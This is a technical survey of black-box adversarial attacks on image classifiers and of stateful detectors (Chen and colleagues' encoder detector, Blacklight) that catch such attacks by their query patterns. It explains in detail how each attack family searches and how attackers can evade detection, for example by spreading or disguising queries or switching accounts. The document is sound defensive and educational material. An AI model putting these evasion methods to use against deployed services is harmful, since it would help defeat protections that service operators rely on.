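# Detecting black-box adversarial attacks by their query patterns, and how far the detectors generalise

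## Black-box attacks and what the defender can see

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Companies often keep such a program on their own servers. A customer opens an account, uploads a picture and gets back a label, sometimes with a probability for every label on the list. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai as examples. Similarly, someone sending email can find out whether a provider's spam filter marks a message as spam but cannot inspect the filter. Each input that someone submits to such a service is a query.

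An attacker can make a classifier of this kind mislabel an input by changing it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attacks of this kind to 1988. In 2004 researchers showed that adversarial examples exist for simple classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks, but it required full access to the network. An attacker who has only an account with the service must usually find the right change by trial and error, and the service receives every input the attacker tries.

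### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Write f for the classifier, x for an ordinary picture, y for its true label and x′ for the altered picture. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where d is a measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that still counts. Without the second condition an attacker could swap a photograph of a dog for one of a stranger-looking dog and claim success. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses the true label in this way. Chen and colleagues require f(x′) ≠ f(x) instead, which comes to the same thing whenever the classifier gets the original right. In a targeted attack the attacker also chooses the wrong label in advance.

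Because of the budget, the attacker has to get one particular picture misclassified. Chen and colleagues' defence does not try to stop someone who would accept any misclassified picture. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so such a person could expect to find one after about 13 ordinary uploads.

To a classifier a picture is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two distances dominate the literature:

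- The largest change to any single value, written L∞.
- The Euclidean distance, written L2: square the change to each value, add up the squares and take the square root.

Suppose an attacker brightens a CIFAR-10 picture by adding 0.05 to each of its 3,072 values. The L∞ distance is 0.05, and the Euclidean distance is 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.77. If the attacker instead changes only one value, by 0.9, both distances are 0.9. The first picture fits an L∞ budget of 0.05 but not a Euclidean budget of 1, while the second fits only the Euclidean budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar.

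Perturbation budgets also differ between papers. Chen and colleagues allow an L∞ change of 0.05, somewhat more than the customary 8/255 (about 0.031), because black-box attacks are harder. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, allow a Euclidean change of up to a tenth of the image's Euclidean length. A success rate measured under one budget does not carry over to the other.

### What the attacker can see

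In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can use them to compute which way to change each pixel to push the classifier towards an error. The attacker adjusts the image accordingly until it becomes an adversarial example. This all happens on the attacker's own machine, so the service receives nothing until the finished image arrives.

A black-box attacker cannot see the parameters, so they cannot compute those directions. Most black-box attackers send queries and work from the outputs, and how much they learn from each output depends on the service. A score-based attack uses the model's class probabilities, also called soft labels. A label-only attack, also called hard-label or decision-based, uses only the chosen label. If a small change to a dog picture lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.91 to 0.89, a score-based attacker knows that the change helped, while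 a label-only attacker sees "dog" both times.

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran score-based and label-only versions of NES, an attack that estimates a useful direction from many random variations of a picture, against a CIFAR-10 classifier. The median score-based attack took 1,961 queries and the median label-only attack 6,447. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a service can hinder attackers by withholding the probabilities or adding noise to them. Chen and colleagues regard label-only access as the most realistic case and tested their defence only in that case. They also report some evidence that a service which returns probabilities is harder to protect.

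Estimates of how many queries an attack usually needs vary widely. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives hundreds to thousands, *Blacklight* gives a thousand to a million, and NIST describes recent methods that typically need fewer than 1,000. Attack designers compete to reduce this number, which also leaves the defender fewer queries to examine.

In a transfer attack, a black-box attacker trains or borrows a substitute model, uses white-box methods to build an adversarial example on it, and sends the result to the target. The target may receive only one query, because the search happens on the substitute. These attacks often work because different models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes.

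### What the defender can see

The operator of the service sees every input and the full list of probabilities, even if customers get only a label. The operator does not know which attack algorithm someone is using, which picture the attack started from, what budget the attacker has in mind, what share of the traffic is hostile, or whether two accounts belong to the same person. Storage is also finite, and Li and colleagues assume in *Blacklight* that the defender wipes the record of past queries every day or two.

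Chen and colleagues proposed using that record of queries to detect attacks. They hypothesised that the sequence of queries someone makes while constructing an adversarial example is distinguishable from the sequences that ordinary use produces. They gave two reasons. An attack moves from one candidate picture to the next in small steps, so successive queries lie close together. And because one label reveals so little, the attacker has to sample many points around each candidate to learn which way to go. They expected ordinary customers to send pictures that have little to do with one another.

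Li and colleagues checked the first half of that reasoning on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. For three attacks, the average Euclidean distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the average distance between randomly paired photographs. But ordinary queries can be much more alike than random pairs. As Lee and colleagues note, a customer who uploads frames from a security camera sends near-duplicates all day. Park and colleagues found that the Blacklight detector flagged none of the shuffled CIFAR-10 pictures they fed it, but flagged 25.47% of pictures of heads from consecutive film frames. Whether the hypothesis holds for a given service therefore depends on who its customers are and which property of the sequence the detector examines.

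A stateful detector stores past queries and compares each new one with them. The older approach, a single-input detector, examines each image alone. During an attack, that image may be a dog with faint noise, which the classifier correctly labels "dog". Many benign photographs are also noisy, so noise alone is weak evidence of an attack. Stronger evidence is that four hundred near-copies of the image arrived in the last hour, but a single-input detector has no record of them.

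Tramèr's paper supplies a deeper reason to doubt single-input detection. Suppose a classifier can reject suspicious inputs, and suppose that it labels a clean picture x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered picture within distance ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and that labels every altered picture within ε/2 correctly:

1. Take an altered picture x̂ within ε/2 of x and run the detector. If it returns a label, use that label.
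2. If it rejects x̂, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for a picture that it accepts. The search must succeed, because x itself lies in that region.
3. Use the label of whatever picture the search finds. That picture is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it is correct.

The reverse construction also works, so robust detection at ε and robust classification at ε/2 are equivalent if one ignores computing time. This equivalence can be used to check published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, where the best known figure without extra training data was about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The search in step 2 is too slow to run on a real network, so the theorem does not prove that good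 single-input detectors are impossible. But it does mean that a claim to have built one deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have solved robust classification.

The proof assumes that the detector is a fixed function of its input, since step 2 uses the detector's output at other points. A stateful detector doesn't meet this assumption because its output also depends on earlier queries. It can accept a picture and later flag the same picture after forty similar ones have arrived. Its task is also easier, because it can interrupt the attacker's search and need not recognise the finished adversarial example. However, it cannot interrupt white-box or transfer attacks, which don't need to search by querying the defended model. Chen and colleagues accept this limitation and propose combining their detector with a separate defence against transfer attacks.

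### Four measures of success

Evaluations of these detectors rely on four quantities:

- The attack detection rate is the share of attacks in which the detector flags at least one query before the attack succeeds.
- Detection coverage is the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags.
- The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce an adversarial example within the query and perturbation budgets.
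- The false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that the detector flags.

The last of these limits the others. A detector that treats more pairs of pictures as similar catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more honest customers. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda and colleagues (2023) treat this trade-off as fundamental to this kind of defence. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless pictures, which would mean a thousand false alarms a day for a service that receives a million harmless queries a day.

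An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without its query budget. The Boundary Attack, a label-only method that starts from a picture of another class and works back towards the original, succeeded in 50.9% of Park and colleagues' undefended trials, which had a limit of 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues let it run for longer, and it always succeeded, after 14,720 queries on average. The two experiments also used different models and distances, but a limit of 5,000 queries would have stopped many of Chen and colleagues' runs.

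Attack detection rate and detection coverage are easy to confuse, but their values can differ widely. In an invented example, an attacker has a photograph of a stop sign and access to a classifier's probabilities. The attacker sends ten slightly different versions of the photograph, all within the perturbation budget. The detector flags a query when its query store, the record of past queries, holds at least five similar ones, and it empties the store after each flag. The service withholds its output for flagged queries and does nothing else.

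| Query | Probability of "stop sign" | Similar queries in store | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 0.98 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 0.91 | 3 | no |
| 5 | 0.84 | 4 | no |
| 6 | withheld | 5 | yes |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0 | no |
| 8 | 0.63 | 1 | no |
| 9 | 0.55 | 2 | no |
| 10 | 0.41 (new label: "speed limit", 0.52) | 3 | no |

The detector caught the attack at the sixth query, before it succeeded. If a hundred attackers each sent a sequence like this one, the attack detection rate would be 100%. But detection coverage would be only 10%, and all hundred attackers would get their adversarial example after losing one output each. A detector that kept its store and flagged any query with at least one similar predecessor would have flagged queries 2 to 10, for a coverage of 90%, and the attacker would have learned only the first probability.

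Chen and colleagues' detector behaves much like the one in the table. It compares each query with the fifty most similar earlier queries and clears the account's record after a flag, so it can flag at most one query in 51. In their tests, the Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries set off 288 flags, which matches that limit. When Li and colleagues ran five attacks against this detector on CIFAR-10, it detected the attacks but flagged only 1.0% to 1.8% of their queries. When the service refused flagged queries but took no other action, 78% to 100% of the attacks still succeeded. The Blacklight detector flagged 68.8% to 99.6% of the queries, depending on the attack, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

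The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older detector. Chen and colleagues meant each flag to close an account, so an attacker flagged 288 times would lose 288 accounts, each perhaps tied to a new phone number or credit card. Li and colleagues assume the attacker already controls many accounts and switches to another when one is closed. Low coverage makes the detector useless under that assumption, but matters much less where accounts are expensive.

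## How each attack family searches and what its queries look like

How a black-box attack searches determines which images the model receives and in what order. Sorting attacks by search method is therefore more useful to a defender than sorting them by the information they need, such as probabilities or labels, as researchers often do. Most attacks belong to one of four families: gradient estimation, boundary following, random search and transfer, though some combine two of these.

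### Gradient estimation

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, showing how strongly each value affects the classifier's output. A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient, but can estimate it by making small changes to the image and comparing the outputs.

Take a picture with only two values, a and b, and a score L that rises as the classifier leans towards the wrong label. Suppose L = 3a + b, but the attacker doesn't know this. The attacker's picture has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, and the attacker sends four variations of it:

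| a | b | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The first two queries give a slope of (2.3 − 1.7)/0.2 = 3 for a, and the last two give a slope of (2.1 − 1.9)/0.2 = 1 for b. The attacker now knows which way to change a and b, and no two of the four queries were more than 0.2 apart.

This method takes two queries per value, so a single step on a CIFAR-10 picture would cost 6,144 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, put the cost of earlier targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers at millions of queries. They proposed using NES (natural evolution strategies), which changes all the values at once. The attacker adds random noise to the whole picture n times and computes

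g = (1/(σn)) Σ L(x + σuᵢ)uᵢ,

where x is the current picture, uᵢ is the i-th noise pattern, σ sets the strength of the noise and g is the estimated gradient. Each pattern counts in proportion to the score it produced, so patterns that raise L pull the estimate towards themselves. Ilyas and colleagues use the patterns in opposite pairs, u and −u, so that the part of the score that both share cancels out.

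The formula gives the same slopes as before for the two-value picture. With σ = 0.1 and the patterns (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the four scores are 2.4, 1.6, 2.2 and 1.8. Multiplying each pattern by its score and adding the results gives (1.2, 0.4), and dividing by σn = 0.4 gives (3, 1). With thousands of values and far fewer patterns, the estimate is rough, but the attacker only needs it to point in a useful direction.

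The attacker then moves every value by a small fixed amount in the direction g indicates, cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation budget, and repeats the process with fresh noise. The search begins at the original picture. Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random target labels and an L∞ budget of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries. They also used a variant to fool Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some of its labels.

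If the service returns only a label, the attacker cannot calculate L for the formula. Ilyas and colleagues replace L with a score found by sending many slightly altered copies of a picture and counting how often the target label comes back. With the default settings Chen and colleagues list for their CIFAR-10 tests, each estimate uses 4 noise patterns with 50 copies each, or 200 queries per step. The copies are, on average, a Euclidean distance of only 0.032 from the picture they surround.

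This substitute score is informative only where some copies get the target label and others do not, which happens close to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes. The label-only attacker therefore starts from a picture of the target class and repeatedly shrinks the permitted distance from the original as far as possible while keeping the target label. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, this raised the median number of queries to 2.7 million.

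In both versions the service receives a cloud of noisy near-copies, then another cloud around a slightly shifted centre, and so on.

### Boundary following

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, needs only labels and works in the opposite direction. The attacker starts with a picture that already has a wrong label but looks nothing like the original, and gradually makes it more similar. For a targeted attack, the starting picture is any picture of the target class. For an untargeted attack it can be random noise. Each round has two steps:

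1. Take a small random step sideways, so that the distance to the original stays the same, and query the result.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again. If the label is now right, undo the step.

The attacker also uses the sideways steps to judge whether the step size is suitable. Up close, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the random sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attacker shortens the steps if far fewer do, and lengthens them if half or more do. The service therefore receives a chain of pictures that keep crossing the boundary. The steps are proportional to the remaining distance, so the queries also get closer together as the attack proceeds.

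Brendel and colleagues ran the attack until it stopped making progress, which took an average of 1.2 million queries for an ImageNet classifier. It produced convincing results much earlier. One run started from a picture of a Dalmatian and altered it to resemble a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries it looked like just a cat to people, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian. The attack also worked on two commercial Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities, though some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

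The Boundary Attack learns little from a step that fails. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses failed steps as well, by combining boundary following with gradient estimation. It starts from a picture of the target class or, in untargeted attacks, from the original mixed with just enough noise to change its label. Each round then has three stages:

1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker blends the current picture with the original and repeatedly halves the interval in which the label changes. At the precision that the paper prescribes for Euclidean distance, this takes 18 queries on a CIFAR-10 picture, all on one straight line.
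2. **Estimate a direction.** The attacker sends noisy copies of the boundary picture, 100 in the first round and more in later ones, and notes which have the wrong label.
3. **Jump.** The attacker moves in the estimated direction, away from the boundary and into the region of the wrong label. If the jump lands on the right label, the attacker halves it and tries again.

The second stage estimates a direction as NES does, but from labels instead of scores. Suppose the two-value picture from before lies exactly on the boundary, and the label is wrong wherever 3a + b is greater than 2. The attacker slightly increases and decreases each value in turn. Both increases produce the wrong label and both decreases the right one. Multiplying the direction of each change by +1 for a wrong label or −1 for a right one, then averaging, gives (0.5, 0.5). This estimate treats a and b as equally important,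 although a matters three times as much. With scores, the same number of queries gave the exact slopes. But Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, for very small changes, the average over many random directions approaches the true direction.

The noisy copies in this stage are very close together. For CIFAR-10, the paper sets their distance from the boundary picture to 1/3,072 of the current picture's distance from the original. Park and colleagues found that HopSkipJump spends 96% of its queries on this kind of estimation, so the straight-line searches account for only a small share of the queries the service receives.

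The estimates save a large number of queries. In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured the median Euclidean distance that each attack had reached:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

With a perturbation budget of 1, HopSkipJump would typically succeed in under 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack would need between 5,000 and 20,000. With a budget of 3, both would typically succeed within 1,000 queries.

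Several later label-only attacks are similar to HopSkipJump. QEBA estimates directions at the boundary in the same way, but draws its noise from a smaller set of patterns. SurFree also moves along the boundary, but uses the boundary's geometry to choose which directions to try instead of estimating a gradient.

Sign-OPT looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original input. To improve a direction, the attacker changes it slightly and uses one query to learn whether the boundary is now nearer or farther. The attacker combines many such answers to work out how to adjust the direction, so Sign-OPT also uses both boundary search and gradient estimation. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes RayS as searching a discrete set of directions without needing a gradient estimate. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions at an approximate boundary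 distance, without locating the boundary exactly for each.

### Random search

In random search, the attacker proposes a change and keeps it only if it helps. The attacker needs scores to tell whether a change helped, but doesn't use them to estimate a gradient.

In SimBA, the simplest example, the attacker raises one pixel value slightly or adds a small amount of one wave-like pattern across the picture. If the score does not improve, the attacker subtracts the same amount instead. On the two-value picture, the attacker would raise a by 0.1, see L rise from 2.0 to 2.3, and keep the change, then raise b by 0.1 and keep that too. Two queries produce two steps of progress, whereas gradient estimation took four queries before the first step.

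Each change affects a different pixel or pattern, so the changes are at right angles to one another and the picture moves away from the original slowly. After 100 successful changes of size 0.2, the Euclidean distance is 0.2 × √100 = 2. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) identifies two weaknesses of this kind of search, its small steps and its inability to undo an earlier bad step.

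In the L∞ version of the Square attack, the attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour by the full perturbation budget. The attacker then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets each colour inside it to the original value plus or minus the full budget, keeping the change if it shrinks the classifier's margin for the correct label. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. Nearly every value differs from the original by the full budget from the first query on, so the attacker only searches for the right arrangement of pluses and minuses.

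Square's queries are much farther apart than those of NES. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and the squares are initially 7 pixels wide, about 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture. A new square can change 147 values by 0.1 each, a Euclidean distance of 1.21, which is nearly forty times the 0.032 in label-only NES. When the squares are 3 pixels wide, the distance can still reach 0.52.

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that, in untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, Square needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier L∞ attack. Square does not estimate gradients, so it also works against defences that only make gradients hard to estimate.

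### Transfer

A transfer attacker searches on a substitute model, so the query store contains no near-copies of the final adversarial image unless the attacker also sent the target model the original image or several adversarial versions.

Some transfer attackers send the target many queries before the attack to collect labels for training the substitute. Li and colleagues describe this variant in *Blacklight*. Because the attacker uses these queries to learn how the target behaves in general, they need not cluster around any one image.

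Transfer attacks often fail. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary ImageNet classifier but only 2.17% of the time against one trained on adversarial examples. Using a substitute trained in the same way raised success rates by only 6.49 percentage points on average. Targeted attacks also transfer less reliably than untargeted ones.

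An attacker can also combine the two approaches. In BASES, the attacker builds the picture on several substitutes and uses the target's responses to decide how much weight to give each one. The target then receives a sequence of related pictures, but most of the search happens on the substitutes.

### How many queries the attacks need

The table below combines two sets of experiments. Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries. Park and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, which are easier, with a limit of 5,000. ECO, which appears only in the first set, tests discrete changes instead of estimating a gradient. Sign-Flip is a label-only attack that randomly flips signs.

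| Attack | Median queries, ImageNet (Li) | Median queries, CIFAR-10 (Li) | Success within 5,000 queries, CIFAR-10 (Park) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, score-based | 10,213 | 1,961 | 98.4% |
| NES, label-only | over 100,000 | 6,447 | not tested |
| Boundary Attack | 69,509 | 2,076 | 50.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | 957 | 99.5% |
| ECO | 3,066 | 760 | not tested |
| SimBA | not tested | not tested | 97.6% |
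| Sign-OPT | not tested | not tested | 99.3% |
| Sign-Flip | not tested | not tested | 95.7% |

Five of the six attacks in the last column succeeded more than 95% of the time within 5,000 queries. Sign-OPT needed 2,221 on average. A few thousand queries is therefore a reasonable estimate for an untargeted attack on small images. Targeted attacks and attacks on larger images usually need more.

These figures depend heavily on settings. Label-only NES on CIFAR-10, with random targets and an L∞ budget of 0.05, took a median of 6,447 queries in Li and colleagues' tests but an average of 325,200 in Chen and colleagues'. Comparing a median with an average may explain part of this fifty-fold gap, but the two teams probably also configured the attack differently. Li and colleagues also found that most attacks that had failed after 100,000 queries still failed when the limit was raised to 200,000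 or 300,000.

Query prices and rate limits do not rule out such attacks. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Clarifai charged about $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500 in 2018. At that price, a median score-based NES attack on ImageNet would have cost about $22 and a median label-only one about $6,500. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright give Google's 2019 limit as 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the score-based attack would have taken under seven minutes and the label-only attack 25 hours.

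### Which traces the attacks share

The table compares what the service receives from each attack.

| Attack | Information needed | Starting point | Typical queries | Spacing of queries | Successive changes | Closeness to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, score-based | Probabilities | Original | 2,000 to 12,000 | Tight clouds | Noise over the whole picture, in opposite pairs | Usually reached only at the end |
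| NES, label-only | Labels | Picture of the target class | 6,000 to millions | Very tight clouds | Noise over the whole picture | Close |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Picture of another class, or noise | 2,000 to 70,000 | Shrinks as the attack proceeds | Random sideways steps, then steps towards the original | Close, often crossing |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Picture of another class, or the original with added noise | 1,000 to 13,000 | Wide jumps between very tight clouds | Steps along a line, then noise over the whole picture | Close, often crossing |
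| SimBA | Probabilities | Original | Up to 5,000 | One small step | One pixel or pattern at a time | Usually reached only at the end |
| Square | Probabilities | Original with stripes | Fewer than earlier score-based attacks | Wider than NES | Square blocks of colour | Usually reached only at the end |
| Transfer | A substitute model | Original, on the substitute | One, the finished picture | No sequence | No sequence | Search hidden from the service |

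All query-based attacks send many closely similar images. Li and colleagues measured the 20- to 380-fold gap between consecutive attack queries and random pairs of photographs using score-based NES, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. They left out label-only NES and ECO because the traces looked similar, and they did not test SimBA or Square. The figures are averages, so they hide HopSkipJump's wide early jumps.

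The perturbation budget limits how far apart an attack's queries can be, but it alone does not force them to be closer together than ordinary pictures ever are. Li and colleagues argue that this closeness is unavoidable because an adversarial example must stay near the original. Two pictures that are each within the budget of the original can still be up to twice the budget apart. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.05, that allows a Euclidean distance of up to 5.54. Chen and colleagues measured the average distance from each CIFAR-10 training picture to its 50 nearest neighbours and found that it was below 5.07 for only one picture in a thousand.

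The queries are close together mostly because attackers choose small steps, which work well, but they have some room to choose larger ones. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the clouds of copies in label-only NES, raising the average distance from the centre from 0.032 to 2.32, the attack still succeeded reasonably often.

Other traces appear only in some attack families. In boundary-following attacks, the service keeps switching between two labels for nearly identical pictures. In score-based attacks that start from the original picture, the service usually returns the correct label until the last query, while the probability of that label falls. An operator who looks for alternating labels would therefore miss NES with scores, SimBA and Square.

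The attacks also differ in how they change the image between queries. NES and HopSkipJump add noise to the whole image, and the angles between their successive changes cluster around a few fixed values. SimBA can change a single pixel, and Square changes a block. HopSkipJump follows the decision boundary and belongs to the same family as the Boundary Attack, but most of its queries are noisy copies used to estimate a direction, as in NES. A detector designed around NES may therefore recognise HopSkipJump more easily than it recognises the Boundary Attack.

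## Detecting queries that resemble earlier ones

All the query-based attacks described above send many pictures that closely resemble one another. A similarity detector flags any query that is too similar to earlier ones. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare four such detectors: the one that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2019, Blacklight, PIHA and their own AdvQDet. All four follow the same steps but measure similarity differently.

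### The common pipeline

Hooda and colleagues describe the shared design in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. A similarity detector has a feature extractor, a query store and a threshold. The feature extractor, written H, turns a picture into a shorter description called its features. When a new query x arrives, the detector does the following:

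1. It computes H(x).
2. It searches the query store for the features closest to H(x).
3. It compares their distance from H(x) with the threshold τ.
4. It flags x if the distance is at most τ.

The detector also stores H(x) so that it can compare later queries with this one. The operator decides separately how to respond to a flag, for example by refusing the query or closing the account.

A detector could skip the feature extractor and compare the pictures value by value, but this works badly. If a picture of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, a person sees the same stripes, but every value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The Euclidean distance between the two versions is √3,072, or 55.4, the largest possible between two CIFAR-10 pictures. Chen and colleagues found that attackers could use small shifts and rotations to escape a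 detector that relied on pixel distances. They also point out that full copies of customers' pictures take up storage and create a privacy risk. Comparing whole pictures is also slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others on a six-core server.

A useful feature extractor therefore produces similar features for an attacker's variations of an image and different features for unrelated images. The features should also be small and quick to compare.

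### The 2019 detector

Chen and colleagues' feature extractor is an encoder, a small neural network that turns a CIFAR-10 picture into a list of 256 numbers. They first trained the network to classify pictures, then replaced its last layer and trained it further on pairs. A positive pair consists of a picture and an altered version of it, for example a rotated, shifted, cropped, brightened or noisy one. A negative pair consists of two different pictures. The training minimises the contrastive loss

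L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²),

where eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of a positive pair, eⱼ and eₙ are the encodings of a negative pair, and ‖ ‖ stands for Euclidean length. The margin m is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to √10.

The loss falls when the positive pair moves closer together. It also falls when the negative pair moves apart, until that pair's squared distance reaches m², or 10. Suppose the squared distances are 1 for the positive pair and 4 for the negative pair. The loss is then 1 + (10 − 4) = 7. If training moves the negative pair to a squared distance of 12, the loss falls to 1, and moving that pair farther apart doesn't reduce it further. Without negative pairs, the network could reach a loss of zero by giving every picture the same encoding.

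The detector keeps a separate query store for each account. For each new query, it finds the 50 nearest encodings in the store and averages their distances from the new one. It flags the query if this average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which they treated as a stream of harmless queries.

Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, because an ordinary picture may have one or two close neighbours by chance but rarely has dozens. The higher threshold forces an attacker to spread the queries more widely. But the detector cannot flag anything until the store holds enough neighbours to average. Chen and colleagues found that the threshold rose steeply up to about 50 neighbours and only slightly after that, so they chose 50.

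In Chen and colleagues' tests, label-only NES and the Boundary Attack each set off about one flag per 51 queries. NES set off 22 times as many flags in total (6,377 compared with 288), but it also made 22 times as many queries (325,200 compared with 14,720).

The number of queries per flag shows otherwise:

- NES: 325,200 / 6,377 ≈ 51.0
- Boundary Attack: 14,720 / 288 ≈ 51.1

The detector clears the account's store after each flag, so it can flag an account at most once per 51 queries. Both attacks reached this maximum, apart from rounding, and NES set off 22 times as many flags because it sent 22 times as many queries. The flag counts therefore don't show which attack is easier to detect. Judging that would require knowing how far below the threshold the average distances fell.

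Chen and colleagues also tested whether the encoder improved detection, by comparing their detector with a version that used plain Euclidean distances between pictures. They disguised the queries of NES by randomly changing their brightness. When the changes moved each query by an average distance of 2.32, the detector raised 264 flags with the encoder and 263 without. When the average was 5.10, slightly above the plain version's threshold of 5.07, it raised 481 flags with the encoder and only 60 without. Ordinary attacks send queries much closer together than this, so the encoder probably matters mainly against attackers who disguise their queries.

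The design has two practical drawbacks. The encoder works only on the kind of image it was trained on, which for Chen and colleagues was CIFAR-10. The search also slows as the store grows. When Li and colleagues stored a million queries together, the detector took 12 seconds to check each new one on a desktop computer, while the classifier itself needed 50 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping a short record for each account.

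### Blacklight

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to search one large store, shared by all users, in a time that hardly depends on its size. It needs no training. Blacklight processes a CIFAR-10 picture, with its values rescaled to run from 0 to 255, in five steps:

1. **Quantise.** Blacklight adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each value. Results of 255 or more wrap around to start again from 0. It then divides by 50 and drops the remainder. If the salt for one position is 30, all values there from 120 to 169 become 3, so most small changes disappear.
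2. **Cut into windows.** It lays the rows of the picture end to end as a list of 3,072 values, then slides a window of 20 values along the list one place at a time. This gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. **Hash.** A secure hash function turns each window into a large number that looks random. Identical windows give identical numbers, but a change to any value in a window gives an unrelated number.
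4. **Keep 50 hashes.** Blacklight stores the 50 largest numbers as the picture's fingerprint. This amounts to a random sample of the windows, except that the same picture always gives the same sample.
5. **Count matches.** It flags the query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes also appear in the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

Blacklight keeps an index that lists the earlier queries containing each hash. It looks up each of the new query's 50 hashes and counts how many of them each earlier query shares. Li and colleagues found that checking a CIFAR-10 image against a million stored fingerprints took 4 to 8 milliseconds.

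Blacklight is faster than the older detector, but its fingerprints take up more space than the older detector's features. A fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, while 256 numbers at 16-bit precision take up half a kilobyte. Li and colleagues measured 12 seconds for the older design, but that time depends on the hardware. Wang and colleagues used a graphics processor to compare one list of 512 numbers with a million others in 8.3 milliseconds.

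Li and colleagues found that Blacklight's detection coverage rose quickly as they increased the quantisation step from 1 (no quantisation) to 50, then levelled off for most attacks. As the step approached 100, Blacklight began to match unrelated pictures, and the false positive rate rose above 0.1%. They chose the window length to suit the pictures, using 50 values for ImageNet because its pictures are large, and also for handwritten digits, whose black backgrounds would otherwise produce many identical windows.

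#### How much one changed value matters

Suppose an attacker changes one value of a CIFAR-10 picture by enough to alter its quantised value. Each value lies in at most 20 windows, or fewer near the ends of the list, so at least 3,033 of the 3,053 hashes stay the same. Blacklight stores only 50 of the 3,053, so the average number of stored hashes that change is at most

20 × 50/3,053 ≈ 0.33,

or about a third of one hash. One of the new hashes may also be large enough to push an old one out of the fingerprint, but this at most doubles the loss. The changed picture still shares 49 or 50 hashes with the original, far more than the 26 needed for a flag.

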